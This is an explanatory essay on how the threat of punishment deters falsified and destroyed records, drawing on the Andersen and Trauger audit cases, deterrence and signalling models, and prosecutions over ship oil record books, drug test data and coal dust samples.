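But Brickey shows that Andersen was in serious trouble before anyone shredded an Enron file. In the Waste Management case, the SEC found that the firm had knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports for years, and the client had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen also paid $110 million to settle a shareholder suit over its work for Sunbeam, another client. By the time the SEC suspended one of the partners involved in the Waste Management case, Andersen had promoted him and put him in charge of managing the firm's risks. He wrote the firm's document retention policy. The Enron audit would have brought lawsuits, and possibly a charge of violating the earlier SEC order, even if Andersen had kept every page.

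Brickey and Hasnas are both arguing for a position. Brickey defends the decision to prosecute, and Hasnas criticizes white-collar criminal law in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian organization. The timing does not settle the matter either. Andersen publicly disclosed the shredding in January, two months before the indictment, and Brickey's description of the lawyers' fears suggests that clients were already leaving. Some of them presumably left because of the audits or the shredding and would have done so without an indictment.

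Still, the firm had survived Waste Management and Sunbeam with its business largely intact. Bad audits and lawsuits might have bankrupted it over several years, but its loss of nine-tenths of its people in under six months is hard to explain without the threat to its right to audit. The indictment probably determined how fast Andersen fell. We can't know whether a smaller Andersen could have survived without the indictment.

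### Section 802

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the verdict and almost three years before the Supreme Court reversed it. The act was therefore a response to the shredding and to the awkward charge that prosecutors had to use.

Section 802 of the act created sections 1519 and 1520. Under section 1519, prosecutors could have charged Duncan for the boxes he destroyed himself, without proving that one person had persuaded another, and the maximum sentence would have been twice as long. Another part of the act added section 1512(c), which also covers people who destroy evidence themselves, if the evidence is for an official proceeding.

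Section 1520, the five-year rule for audit workpapers, would have done little on its own about the shredding at Andersen. The firm's policy already called for keeping the workpapers, and its auditors had shredded mostly other material, such as drafts and notes. Congress also directed the SEC to write further rules on keeping relevant records, and made violating them a crime.

In 2004 the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that Andersen's conviction should stand, partly because most prosecutors would now use section 1519 for document destruction. For that reason, Hasnas called the reversal "virtually meaningless" in practice. He thought it might matter if it marked the start of a narrower reading of white-collar criminal statutes. The later decisions in *Yates* and *Fischer*, which narrowed two of the new provisions, suggest that it may have.

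### Thomas Trauger and the NextCard papers

One of the first people convicted under section 1519 was also an auditor. Thomas Trauger was a partner at Ernst & Young, another of the five big firms, and ran its audit of NextCard, a San Francisco company that issued credit cards over the internet. In March 2001 he approved a clean opinion on its 2000 accounts. On October 31 NextCard announced that bank regulators had made it reclassify some of its losses and that its bank was short of capital, and its shares fell about 80 percent. Regulators seized the business early the next year, at an estimated cost to the federal deposit insurer of $253.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Sues Former NextCard Executives*.

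Trauger expected regulators to look at his audit, so he altered its records to make it look better. The SEC's *In the Matter of Oliver Flanagan* (2003) describes the changes, in findings that Flanagan, his senior manager, neither admitted nor denied. Trauger first had a colleague find out how to reopen the firm's archived electronic files. On a Saturday in November 2001 he marked up printed copies of the workpapers by hand, and Flanagan typed in the changes on a laptop whose clock he had set back to early 2001. They altered the memo summarizing the audit and memos about NextCard's reserves for bad loans and the packages of card debt it had sold to investors. At a later session another manager, Michael Mullen, deleted charts, parts of tables and passages that pointed to problems with the loans NextCard was writing off. Trauger then told Flanagan to search his own computer and delete anything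 that contradicted the new versions.

According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Trauger wanted the audit to look "right on the mark" so that "some smart-ass lawyer" could not second-guess him. His method was subtler than Andersen's because shredding leaves a gap that an investigator can ask about, and Trauger produced a complete file with plausible dates. He and his colleagues gave the altered papers to Ernst & Young's legal department, which handed them to regulators under subpoena.

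It is not clear what first exposed them. Ernst & Young said it began an internal investigation as soon as it learned of the violation, according to the news report *Former Ernst & Young partner arrested*. Much of the evidence seems to have come from inside the audit team. Early in 2002, Trauger told Flanagan to destroy a diskette that held a copy of part of another accountant's hard drive. Flanagan did not destroy it, according to the SEC's *Former Ernst & Young Audit Partner Arrested for Obstruction Charges* (2003), and he later pleaded guilty and cooperated.

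The alterations predated section 1519, and the Constitution does not allow Congress to punish an act retroactively. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Thomas C. Trauger*, therefore based the section 1519 charge on Trauger's sworn testimony to the SEC on April 30, 2003, in which he concealed the alterations when asked about his response to a subpoena for the papers. For the alterations themselves, prosecutors relied on older laws against conspiracy and obstructing a bank examination, because bank regulators were already examining NextCard's bank in November 2001.

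Trauger pleaded guilty to the section 1519 charge on October 29, 2004. The maximum was 20 years in prison, but the judge gave him 12 months, a $5,000 fine and two years of supervised release, LawFuel's *One of the First Sentences Under Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005) reported. The SEC suspended Trauger from practicing before the agency. Mullen also lost that right after a felony conviction, according to the SEC's *Thomas C. Trauger and Michael Mullen* (2005).

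### Deterring people and deterring firms

Andersen's auditors kept shredding documents despite internal warnings, shareholder lawsuits and the start of a formal investigation, then stopped within a day of the subpoena. They apparently were responding to the law, but as if it let them destroy documents until the government formally demanded them. Section 802 set an earlier cutoff. People like Temple and Duncan, who have access to lawyers and careers to lose, are the most likely to notice such a change.

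Trauger's case is less encouraging. He altered the papers before anyone had charged Andersen. But he let the altered papers go to regulators in April 2002, a month after Andersen's indictment, and he misled the SEC a year later, when Andersen had collapsed and section 1519 was in force. By then he could obey the law only by exposing what he had already done. A heavier penalty probably deters people most before the first false entry. After that, it also gives the person more reason to hide what he has done. It can still influence his helpers, though, and Trauger needed helpers to make all the changes. Whatever Flanagan's reason for keeping the diskette, he had much to gain from cooperating once investigators arrived.

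For a firm, the sentence can be the smallest part of the punishment. Andersen could easily have paid the $500,000 fine, but it could not operate without the right to audit. The risk of losing that right did not stop the shredding of Enron files, and may have encouraged it. Temple's notes show that she feared a charge of violating the Waste Management order, which gave the firm a further motive to destroy evidence. Only a tiny fraction of the people who lost their jobs had decided what to shred.

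Ernst & Young cooperated with the investigation of Trauger, and prosecutors charged only individuals. This suggests that firms can gain by turning in their own employees, although Andersen had also reported itself and the government still prosecuted it. One difference was that the misconduct at Ernst & Young involved three auditors who had secretly reopened archived files against the firm's rules, while the reminders at Andersen came from a staff lawyer and senior partners. Andersen also refused to admit guilt as a firm.

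## How does the threat of punishment make a record more believable?

On the morning after the compressor failed, the worker at the cheese plant could write 47 and cost the plant its cheese, or he could write 39. The standard economic theory of deterrence treats this as a comparison of gains and costs. The economist Gary Becker put it into mathematical form in 1968, building on eighteenth-century writers such as Jeremy Bentham. In this theory, as Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, describes it, potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the chance of getting caught and the consequences if they are. A record-keeper who reasons this way falsifies the record when

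g > pS + m

Here g is the gain from the false entry, p is the probability of detection, and S is everything the keeper would lose from the penalty, such as a fine, time in prison, a job or, for a firm like Andersen, the right to stay in business. The keeper's reluctance to lie, expressed in money, is m. The formula assumes that keepers are indifferent to risk, so they treat a 2% chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000.

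### The keeper's choice

Suppose the owner of the plant makes the entry himself. The cheese is worth $100,000, and he has no scruples about lying, so m is zero. (All the figures for the plant are illustrative.) If 2% of false entries lead to punishment, the penalty has to cost him more than $5 million to stop him. If 20% do, it has to cost him more than $500,000. If his dislike of lying were worth $40,000 to him, the threshold at the 20% rate would fall to $300,000.

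A $5 million fine with a 2% chance of detection deters the cheese maker as well as a $500,000 fine with a 20% chance, so a government could choose whichever is cheaper. Becker recommended large fines and little detection, because investigators cost money and a fine only transfers it. Section 1519 similarly combines a 20-year maximum sentence with few prosecutions, though it relies on prison, which is expensive. But few cheese makers have $5 million. If this one has only $600,000, a 2% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of just $12,000. Prison increases what he can lose, but that also has a limit. Once the penalty reaches that limit, only a higher chance of detection will deter him more.

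The threat also weakens if investigators punish honest keepers by mistake. If they catch 20% of false entries but wrongly punish 5% of keepers whose entries were true, lying raises the owner's risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points. The penalty then has to exceed about $667,000 to deter lying.

The gain from a false entry, g, can exceed the value of the cheese, because recording the true reading of 47 might also lead to a fine for poor storage. If that fine is $50,000, the penalty for a false entry has to exceed $750,000 at the 20% rate. A regulator who raises the fine for warm cheese without also raising the penalty for false entries therefore makes the temperature sheets less reliable.

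When the worker makes the false entry, most of the gain goes to someone else. The owner saves the cheese, and the worker gets the owner's goodwill or keeps a job he was afraid of losing. A much smaller penalty may therefore be enough to stop him, which is a reason to threaten employees as well as the firm.

### What the inspector can conclude

The inspector has a clean binder, one with no reading above 40, and wants to know how likely it is to be false. She doesn't know what the owner stood to gain or how he feels about lying. Suppose she is responsible for 100 plants, and 20 of them had a warm morning last year that their owners would like to hide. The other 80 had no warm mornings, so their binders are clean. If 12 of the 20 owners (60%) falsify their records and the other eight record the warm morning, 12 of the 92 clean binders are false, or 13%. If the threat of punishment cuts the share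 who falsify to 5%, or one owner, then 1 of 81 clean binders is false, or 1.2%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. If h is the share of keepers with something to hide and f is the share of those who falsify, the chance that a clean record is false is

hf / (1 − h + hf)

Before opening a binder, the inspector would estimate a 20% chance that the plant had a warm morning. If every plant that had one falsified its records, all 100 binders would be clean, and reading one would leave her estimate at 20%. If 60% of those plants falsified their records, a clean binder would lower her estimate only to 13%. If 5% did, it would lower her estimate to about 1%. A binder that shows a 47 is believable at any of these rates, because no plant gains by inventing a warm room.

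Her confidence should depend on how the threat affects the plants, and she can only estimate that effect. A severe penalty that no plant has heard of does not change f, and if she assumes it does, she will trust binders she should doubt.

### Free lies and costly lies

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models more generally how losses from lying affect the value of a claim. In the model, a sender knows the truth and wants a receiver to believe something more favorable. Lying makes the sender worse off, and each further step away from the truth adds a larger loss than the last. The loss can come from penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying, or an aversion to lying. In the keeper's formula, pS represents the penalties, and m can cover both the effort and the aversion.

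Earlier economists had mostly studied two extreme cases. If lying has no consequences for the sender, and the sender's interests differ enough from the receiver's, the receiver learns nothing, because every sender would make the same flattering claim. If nobody can lie, the receiver learns everything. Some economists justified this second assumption by pointing to penalties that Milgrom and Roberts, quoted by Kartik, described as "sufficiently sure and heavy that false reporting never pays". Kartik's model covers the cases in between, and claims generally carry more information as the consequences of lying become worse for the sender.

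In one worked example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender's bias is how far above the truth he would like the receiver's response to be. If lying has no cost, his claims carry no information once the bias reaches 0.25. If lying has a cost of intensity k, his claims carry some information as long as the bias is below 0.25 + k. The claims of a sender with a bias of 0.4 therefore become partly informative once k exceeds 0.15.

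Even so, senders exaggerate under any finite penalty. Suppose plants rate their own cleanliness out of 100. A plant that deserves a 60 claims 70, and the inspector, who expects exaggeration, treats the 70 as a 60. The plant keeps exaggerating because she would treat an honest 60 as something lower. Since the scale stops at 100, the cleanest plants all claim 100, and she can't tell them apart.

Penalties are also least likely to deter small lies. A penalty that stops the owner from changing a 47 to a 39 may not stop him from changing a 41 to a 40, especially if the penalty grows with the size of the lie. So the inspector has reason to be more suspicious of a long run of 40s than of a run of 36s.

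Kartik also considered senders who can withhold information without penalty. In the outcomes he describes, the receiver assumes the worst about anyone who withholds, so nobody gains by it. Destroying a record is one way to withhold information. A plant that had a warm morning would never need to lose a sheet if it could falsify the entry without risk. The risk of punishment for false entries makes losing the sheet more tempting, and gives the inspector more reason to treat a missing sheet as a bad one.

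Courts sometimes draw this kind of conclusion. A lawsuit accused the investment bank Morgan Stanley of helping with a fraud at Sunbeam, the former Andersen client. According to Sanchirico, the bank repeatedly failed to hand over emails. The judge first shifted the burden of proof to the bank. When the bank still didn't comply, the judge ordered the jury to accept that it had aided the fraud, and to decide only whether the fraud had misled and harmed the plaintiff.

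### Penalties also reward better hiding

Sanchirico objects that a penalty discourages a violation but also gives people who still commit it more reason to hide it. Lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender who faces a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine is $200,000. He credits this observation to the economist Arun Malik and extends it to penalties for the cover-up itself.

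An owner might make a false temperature entry to hide the fact that his cheese got warm. If the penalty for false entries goes up, an owner who still makes one has more reason to hide it, perhaps by forging a repair invoice. A penalty for forging the invoice then gives him a reason to hide the forgery. In the NextCard case, the reset laptop clock and Trauger's misleading testimony were likewise meant to hide the altered papers.

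A penalty that would otherwise deter a false entry can fail if the owner can make the lie harder to detect. Suppose a false entry carries a penalty of $1 million and a 20% chance of detection. The expected penalty is $200,000, which is more than the $100,000 of cheese the owner loses by writing 47, so he writes 47. If he can spend $20,000 on a forged invoice that lowers the chance of detection to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $50,000. Lying then costs him $70,000 on average, which is cheaper than losing the cheese.

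Sanchirico argues that punishing every layer of a cover-up equally could encourage more hiding. In one of his examples, spending another $1,000 on hiding a cover-up lowers the chance of a fine for the cover-up by two percentage points but raises the chance of a fine for the extra hiding by one point. If lawmakers raise both fines from $400,000 to $1 million, the expected gain from the extra hiding rises by $6,000. To discourage it, they would have to punish each layer more severely than the one it hides, but courts can seldom tell the layers apart.

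The federal sentencing guidelines did the reverse when he was writing. A typical sentence for obstruction, for someone with no criminal history, was about 18 months. Obstructing the investigation of that obstruction added about six months, and any further layer apparently added nothing. The changes after Sarbanes-Oxley had raised the first figure by five months and the second by only one. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied at her perjury trial about having lied. Prosecutors did not charge her separately for the lies at trial, but cited them in asking for a sentence of two years and nine months. The judge gave her a year and a day.

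Sanchirico has a similar objection to orders like the one against Morgan Stanley. Suppose a party that is hiding evidence would lose $500,000 if the court found out what it did. If the only punishment for hiding more is that its chance of paying rises from 50% to 90%, that punishment costs it $200,000 on average, less than the $500,000 it is trying to avoid.

### Making cover-ups less effective

Sanchirico would keep the penalties but rely more on investigations and court procedures that make cover-ups less effective. In *Evidence Tampering* (2004), he had already argued for judging trials less by how well they uncover past events than by how they affect future ones. More investigation doesn't always help, though. If $5,000 of coaching can completely neutralize a damaging witness, questioning another witness may just lead to more coaching.

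Courts already make coaching less useful. Witnesses generally have to answer from memory, without seeing the questions in advance, and they get tired. The lawyers questioning them can use notes and software to spot contradictions. Plea deals, protection for whistleblowers and rewards for informants also make accomplices less dependable. Employees who expect such a deal may keep copies of documents that their boss told them to destroy, as Flanagan kept Trauger's diskette. Crew members who report their own ships also give prosecutors evidence. Similarly, the food rules require indelible entries, which are harder to alter whatever the penalty is.

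Sanchirico acknowledges that longer interrogations and more surveillance cost public money and create opportunities for abuse, but he points out that prosecuting people for cover-ups is also expensive.

His argument is a good reason to improve procedure, but it does not show that penalties make records less believable. He is mainly concerned with the resources that offenders waste on hiding, while the inspector wants to know how many clean binders are false. Suppose Congress doubles the penalty for a false entry to $2 million. Any scheme the owner chooses under the new penalty would have cost him no more under the old one. Doubling the penalty therefore can't turn an honest owner into a liar, and it will stop some owners for whom lying was barely worthwhile. For example, the scheme with the forged invoice would now cost $120,000, more than the cheese is worth.

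Sanchirico grants that penalties for cover-ups help deter the underlying wrongdoing, and that they may reduce how much people hide cover-ups overall, because fewer people will have one to hide.

This reply assumes that the gain from lying, g, stays the same. If Congress also raises the penalty for selling warm cheese, g goes up and more owners may lie. The reply also covers only keepers who have not yet lied. As Trauger's case suggested, a heavier penalty for false records can push those who have lied to keep hiding it. It can also leave the inspector with fewer false binders that are harder to recognize, because the remaining ones may be more carefully made.

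### Would most records be accurate anyway?

Most entries in records may be accurate because people keep them routinely and need them, with fear of punishment playing little part. When Martha Stewart's broker called about a stock he expected to fall, her assistant wrote down the message, presumably because that was part of the job. Phone logs and worksheets later provided much of the evidence used to convict Stewart and the broker in 2004 of obstruction and lying to investigators.

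Clean binders can also be mostly accurate without any threat of punishment. Suppose only 20 of the inspector's 1,000 plants had a warm morning, and 60% of those falsify their records. Then 12 of 992 clean binders are false, or 1.2%. The rate was the same in the earlier example, where a fifth of the plants had something to hide and the threat stopped nearly all of them from lying. If the inspector knew only that almost all clean binders were accurate, she could not tell whether the penalty or the rarity of warm mornings was responsible. But without the threat, she would identify from the binders only eight of the 20 plants she most needs to find. If the threat lowered falsification to 5%, she would identify 19.

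People can have reason to keep accurate records even when those records could incriminate them. In a 2024 article, the legal scholar Andrew Jennings asks why criminals keep such records. He answers that a complex, long-running business generates more information than anyone can remember. In his example, a sales executive pays bribes in installments to several people. She needs a ledger of whom she has paid, how much and when, to tell whether she is getting what she paid for. If her colleagues start paying bribes too, each of them needs a ledger and somebody has to combine the figures. Fear of punishment gives her a reason not to keep the ledger at all, so it can't explain why the ledger is accurate.

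The sales executive wants her own ledger to be accurate, but she also needs false paperwork for her employer, because the company's controls are supposed to stop it from paying bribes. Jennings observes that criminals use true records to manage and expand their business, and false ones to get past controls and conceal what they are doing. A record's usefulness therefore gives its keeper a reason to make it accurate if she relies on it herself, but can give her a reason to falsify it if it is meant to satisfy somebody else.

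The temperature sheet is partly for the owner and partly for the inspector. On ordinary mornings, workers may fill it in accurately out of habit and because the readings are useful. But after a compressor failure, a worker who records the true temperature is more likely to be acting out of conscience or because of the threat of punishment.

The threat is also stronger because true records are useful. If the owner writes 39 for the inspector but keeps the real temperatures in a notebook so that he can fix the compressor, the notebook is evidence against him. Investigators may find it or an employee may hand it over, which raises p.

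He could avoid this risk by writing nothing down, but then he would have to run the plant from memory. Sanchirico describes lawyers advising clients not to put things in writing, which leads to some forgotten promises and repeated work. Union Pacific, a railroad facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". Penalties for falsifying and destroying records do little to make a firm create them, so regulators also have to specify which records it must keep.

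### When the threat can work

The formula describes a particular kind of keeper, and even people do not always fit it. AI agents may fit it less well.

Investigators need to be able to identify who kept the record. If five workers fill in the same sheet and nobody initials it, the inspector may prove that an entry is false without knowing whom to punish. Each worker then has almost no chance of being punished. The inspector can penalize the company instead, but that threat deters the workers only if the company supervises them.

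The threat of punishment for lying can deter a false entry only if the keeper also knows the entry is false. A worker who misreads a dial isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a heavier penalty for lying won't correct his mistake. A separate penalty for carelessness might make him look at the dial more closely.

The strength of the threat also depends on what the keeper can lose. A fine means little to an owner who is already bankrupt, though prison or a ban from the industry might still deter him. If he has nothing that a court can take away, S is zero, and the threat won't stop him from lying even if he is sure to be caught.

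A real chance of getting caught is just as necessary, because if p is zero, no penalty is large enough. The keeper's decision about what to record depends on his own estimate of p. A worker who wrongly believes that nobody compares the sheets with the repair invoices will act as if nobody does. If he overestimates how often inspectors check, he may stay honest because he expects checks that never happen.

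Even when a keeper meets all of these conditions, the threat works only if it influences his choice. Critics of Becker's approach, whom Sanchirico cites, doubt that offenders generally know the law, judge correctly what they stand to gain or lose, or decide rationally. The worker may never have heard of section 1519, or he may panic at six in the morning and write the first number that looks safe. If keepers like him would write 39 whatever the penalty, doubling it would not reduce the number of false binders.

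## How are false records caught and punished in shipping, drug manufacture and mining?

In shipping, drug manufacture and mining, inspectors sometimes discover false records themselves, but more often someone who took part in the falsification or witnessed it tells the government.

### The oil record book

Water collects in the bottom of a ship and mixes with oil from the machinery. Under an international treaty called MARPOL, the crew must either filter this oily bilge water before discharging it at sea or store it and hand it over in port. They must also keep an oil record book, which logs transfers between tanks, discharges and failures of the filtering equipment, as the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024). Far from land, nobody outside the crew can see what the ship discharges. Coast Guard inspectors therefore rely on the ship's documents and on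 what the crew tell them, as Judge Garza noted in a 2008 opinion for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

If a Liberian ship dumps oily water in the middle of the Pacific, Liberia can prosecute, because a country has authority over its registered ships everywhere. The United States can prosecute only violations in its own ports and waters, and must refer evidence of any others to Liberia. But a Coast Guard regulation requires ships in American waters to "maintain" an oil record book, so when a ship brings a false one into port, prosecutors charge the crew over the book. Knowingly breaking the regulation is a felony under the *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships*, which implements the MARPOL treaty.

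Denys Korotkiy, chief engineer of the Liberian cargo ship *Donald*, challenged this theory. In May 2022, on the way from South Korea to San Diego, he ordered the crew to dump bilge water into the ocean. He argued that to "maintain" a book means only to preserve it and keep it on board, and that any falsification had happened at sea. One of the three appeals judges agreed with his reading of "maintain". The other two joined four other appeals courts in holding that a ship must arrive with a book that is accurate, or at least not knowingly inaccurate. In *United States v. Nikolaos Vastardis*, the Third Circuit had similarly based an engineer's convictions on "the presence of inaccurate records in U.S. waters", wherever he had made the entries. The dissenter's reading is natural, but it would let a ship comply by preserving a book full of invented entries.

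The evidence against Korotkiy came from comparing the *Donald*'s book with the ship's alarm records. From October 2019 to February 2022, the book showed transfers of about 5.8 gallons of bilge water a day. It then showed none from March 22 to May 24, although the alarm records showed dangerously high water during that period, so the crew must have pumped it somewhere. The book also listed transfers on May 25 and 28, when the alarm records gave no sign that any were needed. A crew member's email from the ship had given the Coast Guard a reason to look. He also told the captain about the email, and the Coast Guard thinks this prompted the entries for May 25 and 28.

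### The *P/S Dream*

In January 2023 the tanker *P/S Dream* was heading for New Orleans with oil-contaminated waste in a tank on its deck. Captain Abdurrahman Korkmaz ordered the crew to pump the waste overboard and clean the tank with soap. They rigged a portable pump, and the job took three days. The oil record book that the Coast Guard later inspected had no entry for the discharge, an omission that falsified the record without leaving a visible gap.

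The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge* reports that one crew member alerted the Coast Guard and shared videos of the discharge and the oil sheen it left on the water. When the ship reached Louisiana, another crew member handed over a recording of an officer discussing what they had done. Prosecutors could therefore compare the ship's record book, which omitted the discharge, with video of it.

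The judge sentenced Korkmaz to eight months in prison for a pollution-law offense and obstructing the Coast Guard's investigation. The two companies that operated the ship, one based in Dubai and the other in Turkey, pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction and breaking the pollution law. The court ordered them to pay $2 million, including $500,000 for marine environmental projects, and put them on probation for four years under a plan of audits and inspections. Their senior managers knew the captain had arranged to dump the waste, and he told company representatives afterward. The department's announcement mentions no charges against any of these managers or representatives personally.

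### When the company already knows

V.Ships Norway, another ship operator, had a chance to stop the dumping. From February to August 2022, a hose on its tanker *Swift Winchester* carried oily waste into the sewage tank, and the waste then went into the sea. A low-ranking member of the engine crew told a company superintendent, who looked in the sewage tank and found what appeared to be oil. The company dismissed the chief engineer, but his replacement had the crew hose down an oily filter on deck so that the waste ran overboard.

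The company had punished one person for the dumping, but nobody had corrected the record book, and the ship still entered two American ports with the discharges left out. A crew member told the Coast Guard about them during an examination and provided photographs and video. V.Ships pleaded guilty in August 2025 and paid a $2 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*.

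The crew of the bulk carrier *ASL Singapore* used a portable pump and a flexible hose, which sailors and prosecutors call a "magic pipe", to empty bilge water straight into the sea. They were already doing this when Chief Engineer Wang joined the ship in October 2023, and he let it continue. When the ship arrived in New Orleans in February 2024, he presented the Coast Guard with record books that he knew were false. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Chief Engineer of Vessel Guilty of Obstruction* (2025) that he was sentenced to three months in prison. The ship's owner presumably saved money by not treating the water, but the announcement concerns only Wang.

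### Paying the crew to talk

The pollution act lets a court pay up to half of the criminal fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction". In a 2007 case against Overseas Shipholding Group, which ended with $37 million in penalties, a dozen crew members received $437,500 each, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One of them had kept a secret journal of the dumping inside another book.

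The reward can raise p, the detection probability, because dumping takes several people and any of them could report it. Suppose six crew members know about the hose and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If the prospect of an award raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 62%. In practice they don't decide independently, since one threat from the captain may silence all six. The captain can also try to tell fewer people, but he still needs someone to hold the hose.

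A larger fine may raise p as well as S, the keeper's loss if caught, because the maximum award is half of the fine. However, the award comes only from the fine under the pollution act. If Korotkiy had won his argument about "maintain", prosecutors could still have charged engineers with obstruction for showing the Coast Guard a false book, but in many cases there would have been no such fine to share with the crew.

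Because a foreign company could ignore a fine, the act makes the ship itself liable. If the authorities have reasonable cause to think a ship may face a fine, they can stop it from leaving port until the owner posts a bond.

Most of the ship cases that reach court seem to start with a report from the crew. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) gives a Justice Department estimate of over 50%. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) describes a law firm's review of 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017, which credited informants in 76. The firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in a high figure, but the Justice Department's estimate is also more than half. Nobody knows how many false books pass through American ports unnoticed, so neither figure shows how likely a false record is to be caught. The figures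 also don't show that rewards prompted the reports, since some informants would have come forward without them.

Critics in the shipping industry complain that crew members collect evidence for months and wait until they reach an American port, instead of telling the company official responsible for such reports. The delay lets more oil into the sea, but on the *Swift Winchester* someone did tell the company, and the record book stayed false. A more serious worry is that an informant who stands to collect half of a fine has a reason to exaggerate, though this is less of a concern for courts when the informant brings a video.

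Chief Engineer Kirill Kompaniets dumped about 10,000 gallons of oily water off the Louisiana coast, and a crew member reported him through social media. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Chief Engineer Sentenced to Prison for Discharging Oily Waste*, he destroyed the printouts of the ship's alarms, told subordinates to lie and to delete evidence from their phones, and drew up a document accusing the informant of poor work. He got a year and a day in prison. Most of this extra hiding, which Sanchirico warned about, consisted of controlling witnesses.

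### Tests that nobody can repeat

Drug companies must test their products and keep the results. A false result is hard to correct later because the test often uses up the sample. A second sample from the same batch may not help, because many results describe a drug at a particular time. In a stability test, for example, a laboratory measures the drug at set intervals to check that it will last until its expiry date. If nobody tests it at three months, a test at eight months shows only its condition at eight months.

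Laboratory software can keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who created, changed or deleted each result and when. If a chemist runs a test four times and reports only the result that passed, the audit trail will show the other three. The trail is useful only if the laboratory turns it on and the chemist can't edit it or reset the clock, as Trauger's colleague did on his laptop.

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, falsified the dates of stability tests in its reports to the FDA. It ran some tests weeks or months later than it claimed, and ran others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart, according to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013). Even if the measurements were genuine, they could not show how the drugs aged without the correct dates, and by the time the false dates were discovered,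 it was too late to run the tests on schedule.

On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Four were for false statements to the FDA, under section 1001 (Skadden, *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement*, 2013). The other three were violations of the drug laws, which involved selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and failing to report that drugs did not meet specifications (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*, 2013). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* notes that "adulterated" covers any drug made with methods or controls that fall short of good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

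Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. Of this, $130 million was a criminal fine and $20 million a forfeiture. The other $350 million settled civil claims under the False Claims Act and similar state laws, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The federal act lets the government recover money it paid because of false claims, and lets private informants sue on its behalf for a share of the recovery.

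Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, had filed such a suit. He received about $49 million, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). Thakur said he went to the authorities because the company knew about the problems and failed to correct them. His lawyer called him the original source of the government's information. The lawyer was speaking for his client, but the award makes the claim plausible.

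The false dates helped Ranbaxy keep drugs on the American market, and the company was punished for them. Its plea did not convict any individual, such as an analyst who ran a test late or a manager who signed the report. The testing happened in India, where American prosecutors would have had trouble reaching the people involved.

### A sample that never existed

An inspector can sometimes get the truth just by asking. In December 2025 FDA investigators spent five days at Laboratorios Jaloma, a maker of nonprescription drugs in Guadalajara, Mexico. A microbiologist there had recorded the collection of routine samples. Under questioning, the microbiologist admitted that nobody had taken them. The same person also admitted to routinely counting bacterial colonies before the end of the required incubation period, which would miss any that grow slowly. The agency described both in its warning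 letter of May 22, 2026, *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V.*

The plant's electronic records would not have helped much. Nobody had turned on the audit trail for an instrument used to test ingredients, the dates on its files were wrong, and investigators could not find several of the files. The firm had no backups. Even a working audit trail would not have caught the invented samples, because it records only what happens on the computer, and no test had been run.

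The FDA's letter does not explain why the microbiologist made the entries. Skipping the samples saved the microbiologist work and spared the firm from results that might have held up a product. The letter mentions no prosecution. The agency told the firm to investigate how far its inaccurate records went, but the main consequence was an import alert. The FDA had placed all of the firm's drugs on the alert in April, which lets it refuse them entry to the United States. For a firm that wants to sell to Americans, an import alert may be a heavier penalty than a fine, and the FDA does not have to prove a guilty mind to impose it.

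### Coal dust

Breathing coal dust causes black lung, an incurable disease that has killed tens of thousands of miners. Federal rules require mine operators to measure the dust in the air where people work. A miner in one of the dustiest jobs wears a pump for a full shift to collect a sample that shows how much dust he was exposed to. If the reading is too high, the operator has to improve the ventilation, spray more water or control the dust some other way, which can be expensive and slow production.

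A mine can falsify an instrument's reading by sampling the wrong air. In July 2018 a grand jury charged eight former officials of Armstrong Coal, which ran two mines in western Kentucky, with conspiring to defraud the federal mine safety agency and making false statements about test results. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Former Officials At Two Western Kentucky Mines Charged With Cheating On Safety* that officials took the pumps off miners early in the shift and left the pumps in clean air. They also allegedly replaced the miners who ran the dustiest machines with others who weren't wearing pumps, and submitted results for days when the mine was not operating. Results invented for those days are much easier to disprove than real samples of the wrong air.

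According to the indictment, the company saved money by avoiding ventilation and production controls. The miners breathed the dust, and some of them had also helped to cheat. Mike Wilson, one of those who alerted inspectors, told reporters that he had tampered with pumps at every mine where he worked. "You had to do it their way or you didn't stay," he said in Louisville Public Media's *Federal Prosecutor Charges Coal Company With Faking Dust Samples* (2018). He and two others went to a lawyer in early 2014. The company fired one of the three, who won his job back in a discrimination suit and then left because of constant harassment. In shipping, a sailor who reported similar cheating might have received a share of the fine.

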